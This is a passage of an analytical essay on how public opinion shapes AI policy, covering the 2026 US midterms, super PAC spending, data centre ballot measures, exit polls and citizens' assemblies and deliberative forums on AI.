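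California's 2018 privacy law is an unusually clear example of such anticipation. A property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had collected more than 600,000 signatures for a vote on strict privacy rules. Companies expected to lose the vote, and the legislature would have found a law passed by voters very hard to amend. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his proposal if the legislature passed a law first, and it did so within about a week, just before the deadline. No large protest took place. About 20 other states have since passed privacy laws.

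The threat worked because it had a date, a text and a good chance of passing, none of which general unease about AI can provide. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, combined their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. OpenAI would have had little reason to make this deal if it had expected voters to ignore the subject.

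Companies sometimes change their products too. Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends or fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them in late 2025. Parents had sued the company over teenagers' deaths, so it may have feared judges more than public opinion. The two fears are hard to separate, since jurors are drawn from the same public and public hostility encourages legislators to investigate.

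Companies can also support a law because they expect something worse if they refuse. That may be why OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's laws. They may also believe that the rules are right, prefer one clear standard to many, or hope that the costs will burden smaller rivals. Internal documents or later testimony could settle which of these motives mattered. Robert McFarlane's account, for example, did much to show that the nuclear freeze movement had worried the Reagan White House.

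One weakness of this kind of influence is that companies can often calm the public more cheaply than they can fix the problem. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in the early 2000s but remained an oil company. A published safety plan can likewise reassure people without making an AI system safer. The plan may still be useful, since journalists, investors and regulators can hold the company to its promises. But by reassuring people, a company could reduce demand for regulation, as the thermostat model predicts a law would, without leaving regulators a law to enforce.

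### Demand that parties do not meet

If most voters want action on AI, an ambitious party ought to offer it. Battiston and colleagues used their three-country survey, which ran from 10 October to 4 November 2024, to investigate why parties had not. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, which was invented but presented as a politician's, while a control group read none.

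In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on the subject, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions about it. This supports the idea of unmet demand, but not all of that demand was for restraint, since 12% of the group chose the petition in favour of promoting AI.

Across the whole survey, almost 43% said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% went on to sign it on Change.org. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the questionnaire, when many people may have lost interest. The study scales the 3% up to 6.8 million potential signatures in the United States alone. That is too hopeful, because it assumes that every adult would be shown the petition after a long survey on the subject.

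The statements changed demand for intervention more than willingness to act. The pessimistic statement raised demand by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. The paper's main conclusion, that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, therefore holds for only two of the three statements. On this evidence, a party that campaigned on AI's dangers would not have made people more or less willing to act.

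Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties stay quiet because they do not benefit from taking sides on AI. The balanced petition received 52% of the actual signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views, whereas parties often look for issues that strengthen them. The pessimistic statement increased support for traditional left-wing policies, such as higher minimum wages, little more than the other statements did. Since nobody knows which workers will gain or lose from AI, a party cannot easily tell whose votes it would win.

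These explanations fit the results, but the experiment did not test them on politicians. Its effects on policy views had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. Reading one statement is very different, though, from hearing a party repeat the same message for a year. Because American Democrats and Republicans have swapped positions on AI, a party now has a better idea of which voters are worried, and more reason to test whether those voters will reward it.

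## AI in the 2026 US elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest test so far of whether concern about AI turns into votes. Voting takes less effort than marching, and many candidates had campaigned on AI or data centres. Democrats won control of Congress, and communities in nine states voted to restrict data centres. The local votes are much better evidence that AI influenced how people voted than the congressional results are.

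### The money on each side

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates, tried to influence who would write AI law. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light national rules instead of separate state laws. It announced early on that donors had committed $140 million. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), its biggest donors were Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, who gave $25 million, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

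Public First wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic and people close to the company. Both networks' backers promote AI, so this was largely a contest within the industry. The smaller Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

Many of the two networks' advertisements did not mention AI. One advertisement against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. Campaign professionals choose subjects they expect to win votes, so the omission suggests that they did not expect AI to win many. A candidate's victory or defeat after such a campaign is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

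The advertisements could still serve the donors' purpose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator considering an AI bill would notice what had happened to Bores, even if voters who saw the advertisements never learned why the donors had paid for them.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped create the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the party's primary on 23 June was the decisive contest.

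Super PACs that favour AI regulation spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

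Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have helped, but the $19 million in support could also explain his rise. The attacks may equally have lost him the few thousand votes he needed. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

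One race is not enough to determine which of these accounts is right, because nobody can observe how the vote would have gone without the advertisements. Even a perfect measure of the advertisements' effect would not show whether Manhattan Democrats wanted AI regulated, since both leading candidates supported regulation.

The results of other June contests were mixed. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. But Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from the same state, beat a challenger who had attacked him for not opposing a huge data centre.

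### Why the win rates mean little

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a tally from just after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point. Its candidate later lost one of them, the Senate race in Mississippi.

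Leading the Future's higher win rate does not show that its money was more effective, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose, with invented odds, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It can expect about 41 winners (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 = 41.2), as many as Leading the Future had, even if its money has no effect. A fairer measure would be the number of actual wins minus the number forecasters expected before the spending began.

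Both networks spent most of their money on primaries. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and HR NEWS summarises the analysis. By late October, the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge thinks they held back once they saw how people felt about data centres and AI. Leading the Future gave a different reason, which could also be true. It said money does more in primaries to make candidates known and influence their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

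The industry's defeats are just as easy to misread. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. All nine losing candidates were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. The count also combines groups with opposite aims. In the Alabama race, one of the nine losses, the AI money came from Public First, which had supported the losing Republican in his primary.

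Leading the Future suffered its most embarrassing loss in South Carolina. Two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator, in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She still lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, though the result does not show that voters punished her for accepting the industry's help.

### What voters said they would do

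Before the elections, about seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Pew found that 58% disliked politicians who supported building data centres near their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Such answers greatly overstate how many votes will change, as did those in Demand Progress's 2025 poll on pre-emption. The question mentions no party, opponent or other issue, and many of those who agree would have voted for the same candidate anyway.

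The seven in ten can shrink as quickly as the majority in the hypothetical district of 100,000 adults. If 90% of the seven in ten have already decided how to vote, half of the rest know where the candidates stand on AI, and a fifth of those who know care enough to decide on it, the issue changes 0.7% of all votes. It may change none when both candidates want regulation, as Bores and Lasher did.

A conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's, but with candidates instead of policy proposals, would better reflect how people vote. It would probably show a much smaller effect than the seven-in-ten figure suggests.

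### Data centres on the ballot

Ballot measures on data centres let people vote on that issue alone. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers counted slightly different numbers of measures but found the same lopsided result.

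Across these contests, 77% of voters opposed data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Majorities for the nuclear freeze and for labels on genetically modified food had shrunk between the polls and the vote, but the majority against data centres did not. Data Center Resistance, a group opposed to the industry, says technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, voters heard a good deal of the industry's case and it failed to persuade most of them.

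However, the places that voted were not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, which are unlikely in towns where hardly anyone minds data centres. Of the 40 successful measures, 21 were in Ohio (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026). A statewide poll published in October found that 57% of Ohio adults supported legal restrictions and limits on the largest data centres' use of power. That is still a majority, but a statewide vote might have been fairly close.

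"Restrict" also covers very different rules. Some places banned data centres outright, while others required local approval or paused construction for 180 days. A common rule in the Midwest applied only to data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that some votes were advisory. Many projects that already have permits will probably go ahead, because state law often protects existing approvals.

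These votes may also have had little to do with AI itself. In August, survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about data centres and had them explain their views in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65% opposed having one built in their community. Of all respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry.

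CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from its exit poll that people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. The ballot measures show that people will organise and vote against data centres, but not that they would also vote for safety tests on AI models, which were not on these ballots.

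### Why exit polls seem to disagree

In polls of people who had voted, figures for AI's importance ranged from 1% to 56%, depending on the question. The highest comes from NBC's exit poll, as reported by Free Press Journal. The lowest comes from Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, which reports on a Newsweek event where the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, presented its findings. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* gives results from the CNN Voter Poll.

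| Source (poll) | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press Journal (NBC) | Voters | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| CBS News | Voters | Data centres were a major factor | Over half |
| Scripps News (CNN) | People who voted for a Democrat for the House | Data centres were crucial | Under 30% |
| Mills (Cygnal) | People surveyed after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

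People could call any number of things a major factor, and many probably chose several, which would make that figure high. The 1% is so low because it leaves out everyone who cared about AI but cared more about something else. NBC and CBS have shared exit poll interviews in past elections, so their similar results may not be independent.

The CNN question is the most informative of the four because the same voters also rated other issues. Among people who voted for a Democrat for the House, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% the cost of living. The share for data centres was less than half of either, but close to the 28% for immigration enforcement. AI had ranked near the bottom of most lists in June, so the result suggests that data centres, at least, had become a serious secondary issue for Democratic voters.

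Surveys by campaign groups need more caution. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Demand Progress, which opposes pre-emption, surveyed 1,000 voters from 13 to 17 November. Both groups benefit if politicians believe the issue wins elections. People questioned ten days or more after a vote may also repeat explanations they have since heard in the news. Even a real lead on an issue may not have changed any votes, since people tend to prefer their own party on most subjects. In the CNN poll, about half of the people who voted for Democrats thought neither party could handle AI better.

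### Whether AI changed who won

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centres won in Republican territory. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium, was elected governor of Texas. Democrats also won the governorship of Georgia on a platform that included a moratorium. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law, unseated a Republican congressman.

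*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) presents victories like these as a rejection of the AI industry. But the victories alone don't show why these candidates won, and Democrats did well across the country. CBS News (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses mainly to the economy. In the CNN poll, 98% of those who voted for Democrats disapproved of Trump's presidency, and 95% thought military action against Iran had been wrong. These figures are very hard to reconcile with one investment analyst's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

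The August survey is the best evidence that data centres helped Democrats. Among people who opposed having one nearby, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. However, people already moving towards the Democrats may have adopted the party's position on data centres, rather than the other way round. The survey also measured voting intentions more than two months before the elections.

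CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, but these opponents still voted mainly for Republicans.

Yet AI could have decided a close race by influencing few voters. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so Brown's lead of 4.9 points would have disappeared if about one voter in 40 had switched from Brown to Husted. No national exit poll can rule out an effect that small. Even if all of Cygnal's 1% had switched, they would not account for Brown's lead, but they would be enough to decide a race won by less than two points.

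Comparing districts would be a better way to find out. In *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way*, Allen and Baustin (2026) reported in June that companies were building more than 200 data centres in dozens of competitive House districts. If, for example, the Democratic vote share rose by six points between 2024 and 2026 in districts with new data centres, and by five points in otherwise similar districts without them, the one-point difference would be a rough estimate of the data centres' local effect.

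Such a comparison has two weaknesses. Companies choose data centre sites for cheap land and power, so the districts may also differ in ways that affect voting. And if anger about electricity prices or Trump's support for the industry moved voters equally in both groups of districts, the comparison would not detect it. Interviewing the same voters repeatedly could help with the second problem by showing whether people who turned against data centres also changed their vote, and which change came first.

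On present evidence, AI probably moved some votes towards Democrats, mostly because of data centres, but was not a main cause of their victory. The elections provide hardly any evidence about fear of AI catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, but he also talked about technology billionaires building bunkers, and he won too easily for talk of extinction to have decided the result.

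### How politicians and donors reacted

Politicians and donors seem to have taken the issue more seriously than the vote counts alone justify. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Both donors made these decisions before the November election, so they could not have been responding to its results.

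Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a left-wing advocacy group, predicts that members of Congress will now fear voters on AI more than the industry's money. That is more plausible for Democrats than for Republicans, whose voters mostly stayed loyal despite disliking data centres. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the elections that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of regulation will therefore probably have to persuade Republican senators, who have seen little sign that their voters would punish them for refusing.

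## Citizens' assemblies and public consultation on AI

Governments and companies can invite a small group of people to study AI and give advice, without waiting for the public to vote, march or write letters about it. In the invented district of 100,000 adults, this would skip the steps of salience and action, because the organisers approach people who would otherwise have done nothing. It would not guarantee a response, since the government or company can still ignore the advice.

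A citizens' assembly brings randomly selected people together for several days to learn about a subject, discuss it and agree on recommendations. People in a deliberative poll also learn and discuss, but instead of agreeing on recommendations they answer a survey before and after, which lets researchers measure how their opinions changed. Both go further than the Maryland survey's briefings, because participants talk to one another and question experts.

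### How an assembly works

One of the most recent assemblies took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, commissioned it and organised it with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each stage.

The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 participants from these 177 by a weighted lottery, which gives members of under-represented groups a better chance. For example, if people without a degree made up 60% of the population but only 50% of the volunteers, each volunteer without a degree would need 1.5 times a graduate's chance of selection.

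The 40 participants then met over two weekends:

1. On the first day they agreed on rules for their discussions, heard a professor explain how AI works and talked to two members of parliament.
2. On the second they questioned more experts and, in small groups, identified eight clusters of issues.
3. On the third they reduced the eight to five and set objectives for each.
4. On the last they drafted proposals, debated them all together and settled disagreements by voting.

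They produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In an exit survey, participants on average reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The organisers call the proposals a basis for further political reflection, and no authority is known to have acted on them.

Only about one in 40 of the people invited had volunteered, and a lottery can correct for education or politics but not for interest in the subject. EPFL also stood to gain from the result, because one proposal was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. The professor who introduced the subject works at the centre that commissioned the assembly. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject may not notice what a briefing leaves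 out.

Before the assembly, 63% of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the final proposals deals directly with that danger, although the preamble includes a call to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself. Perhaps the experts spent little time on it, or participants preferred to focus on problems Switzerland could solve.

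### Whether discussion changes minds

Meta has commissioned the best-documented deliberative polls on AI from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the largest, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend in October 2023 considering how chatbots should treat their users (Chang, Ciesla et al., *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). They studied arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed them in small video groups moderated by software, and put questions to panels of experts.

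Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions. Researchers subtract the change in this control group from the change among participants, because opinions can change without discussion. In the United States, for instance, the control group's rating of letting AI assistants give potentially offensive answers fell by 0.58 points.

Participants' ratings changed significantly more or less than the control group's on some proposals in every country, from four in the United States to 11 in Spain. In total, 30 of about 150 comparisons were significant, whereas chance alone would produce seven or eight. The clearest change was about privacy. Relative to the control group, American participants' average rating of chatbots using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.6 points, from about 5. Their rating of the same practice when users knew about it and could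 delete their history rose by 0.5 points. Brazilians' ratings moved in the same directions.

Participants in all four countries also became more positive about AI in general. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. These figures compare participants only with their own earlier answers, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%. Trying one may have persuaded people more than any argument did.

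Meta held another forum in October 2024, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A year later, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in a forum on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, preferred to give agents low-risk tasks. They were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it.

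It is hard to find a decision that followed from any of these forums on AI. Meta says the results inform its products, but its one concrete example is a tool for muting speech in virtual worlds, which came out of an earlier forum on harassment. The forums also kept to questions that suited the companies. Participants discussed how humanlike chatbots should be and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them, but not how fast companies should build more powerful systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six companies in the 2025 forum.

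### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

Anthropic went further in 2023 and trained a model on what people had asked for. It already trained its Claude models using a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, it asked 1,002 American adults to help write a new constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

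Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's suggestions for how a chatbot should behave. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A suggestion's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did. A suggestion needed 0.723, so one that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would fall just short, at 0.72. One that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group supported would score only 0.475, even though most participants agreed with it.

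*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method reduces this problem because a majority can't simply outvote the other group. But with only two groups, a small minority within either one could still lose every vote.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public emphasised impartiality more, as well as making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in tests of language and maths, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

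The public's model was also slightly less likely to give the same answers as Americans, whatever their political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give political opinions. If so, following the public's instructions to be impartial made the model represent the public's views less well.

Participants voted without discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether talking to each other would have changed their minds. Agreement was also easy to reach because nobody had to choose between conflicting principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Huang and colleagues left those conflicts to the model and acknowledge that settling them would need much more human input. The experiment had a small practical result when Anthropic added one of its principles, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3, released in March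 2024.

### When governments ask

In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its foreign ministry organised a citizens' panel on AI. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and then selected 60 members at random (Agence Europe, 2024). The panel met over three weekends and wrote nine broad messages, which the organisers hoped would inspire the EU's agenda for the next five years. The EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later policy.

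Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, consider the panel a case of "citizenwashing", meaning consultation that makes existing policy look as if the public had chosen it. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* reports that participants received no initial briefing on what AI is. The organisers gave them a list of films and books, including one by the president of Microsoft. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. After participants criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the choice of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the participants' view. The final messages favoured European leadership in AI, private investment and low taxes.

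This is good evidence that the organisers steered the discussion, but weaker evidence that the panel simply approved EU policy. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU itself acknowledged that the participants' concerns, especially about deepfakes and the environment, were some distance from the content of the AI Act. The EU banned AI-generated intimate images two years later, but there is no sign that the panel influenced the ban.

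The European Commission has since consulted about 150 people from all 27 member states on protecting democracy, with AI as one of several topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations in November 2026, and that the Commission says these will inform its work.

| Process | Commissioned by | Participants | Change in opinion | Decision that followed |
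|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic, Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 | Not measured | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| Forum on chatbots, 2023 | Meta | 1,545 | More positive about AI, stricter about consent | None known |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60 | Unclear | None known |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | EPFL AI Center | 40 | More favourable to AI | None known |
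| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Six companies | 503 | Unclear | None known |
| EU panel, 2026 | European Commission | About 150 | Unclear | Too early to tell |

Campaigners want assemblies to have a larger role. Citizens' Track on AI is trying to make them part of international negotiations, including the United Nations dialogue on AI governance that began in July 2026. Few members of the public have joined in so far. A UK Parliament petition for a citizens' assembly whose recommendations the government would have to enact closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures.

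### How much say the public should have

Decisions about AI affect everyone, including people who never chose to use it, and many people think such decisions need the consent of those they bind. Elections provide some consent, but few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and companies with their own interests make many of the decisions. For example, a company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot has a reason to make it humanlike, whatever users would prefer on reflection. In the Swiss questionnaire, only 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities.

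Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that a citizens' assembly could help rival AI companies and governments slow down together. They compare these rivals to hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare alone if he expects the others to leave. Rivals therefore need assurance that everyone is keeping to a slower pace. Evaluators who work with a laboratory and apply that laboratory's own risk limits cannot give a rival government this assurance, so they propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments.

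This works only if each side really prefers a shared slowdown to winning. An assembly also can't inspect a laboratory's computers, so it would still depend on evaluators. The US government might not trust an assembly whose Chinese members could face punishment at home for disagreeing with their government.

Critics of public involvement point out that AI is technically complex. Defenders usually reply that experts can explain the facts and leave the public to judge values, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for better medicine. That division of labour is sensible but depends on good briefings. At an EU panel on virtual worlds in 2023, Petit and Oleart heard a participant ask for a definition of the metaverse while the group was finalising its recommendations. Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so whoever chooses the experts can influence the outcome.

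Another objection is that public opinion is too changeable to guide policy. Deliberation is meant to address this by replacing quick survey answers with considered ones. In Meta's 2023 forum, most ratings did not change measurably more than the control group's. But participants took the second survey soon after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the changes that did occur lasted.

Members of a citizens' assembly form their opinions after hearing arguments that the rest of the public has not heard. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that an assembly asks everyone else to defer blindly to a few people: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." One reply is to let voters decide on an assembly's proposals. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban the following year.

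Assemblies are also slow compared with AI development. The Belgian panel took about two months from its first session to its last, and Stanford published the results of Meta's October 2023 forum the following April. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse consultation responses in Cambridge, England. Such tools do not shorten the time people need to learn and talk. Assemblies are therefore a poor way to respond to an incident in progress, but they could settle in advance which risks would justify a halt.

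The danger of citizenwashing is harder to address, because organisers usually choose the question, the experts and how the results are used. An independent organiser and a government commitment to respond publicly to each recommendation would help. Participants could also be free to reject the premise of the question, for instance by asking whether a system should exist at all. Even a firm promise may not be enough. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others, and the convention's members later rated the government's response poorly. Politicians risk little by breaking such a promise unless many people outside the assembly are ready to hold it against them.
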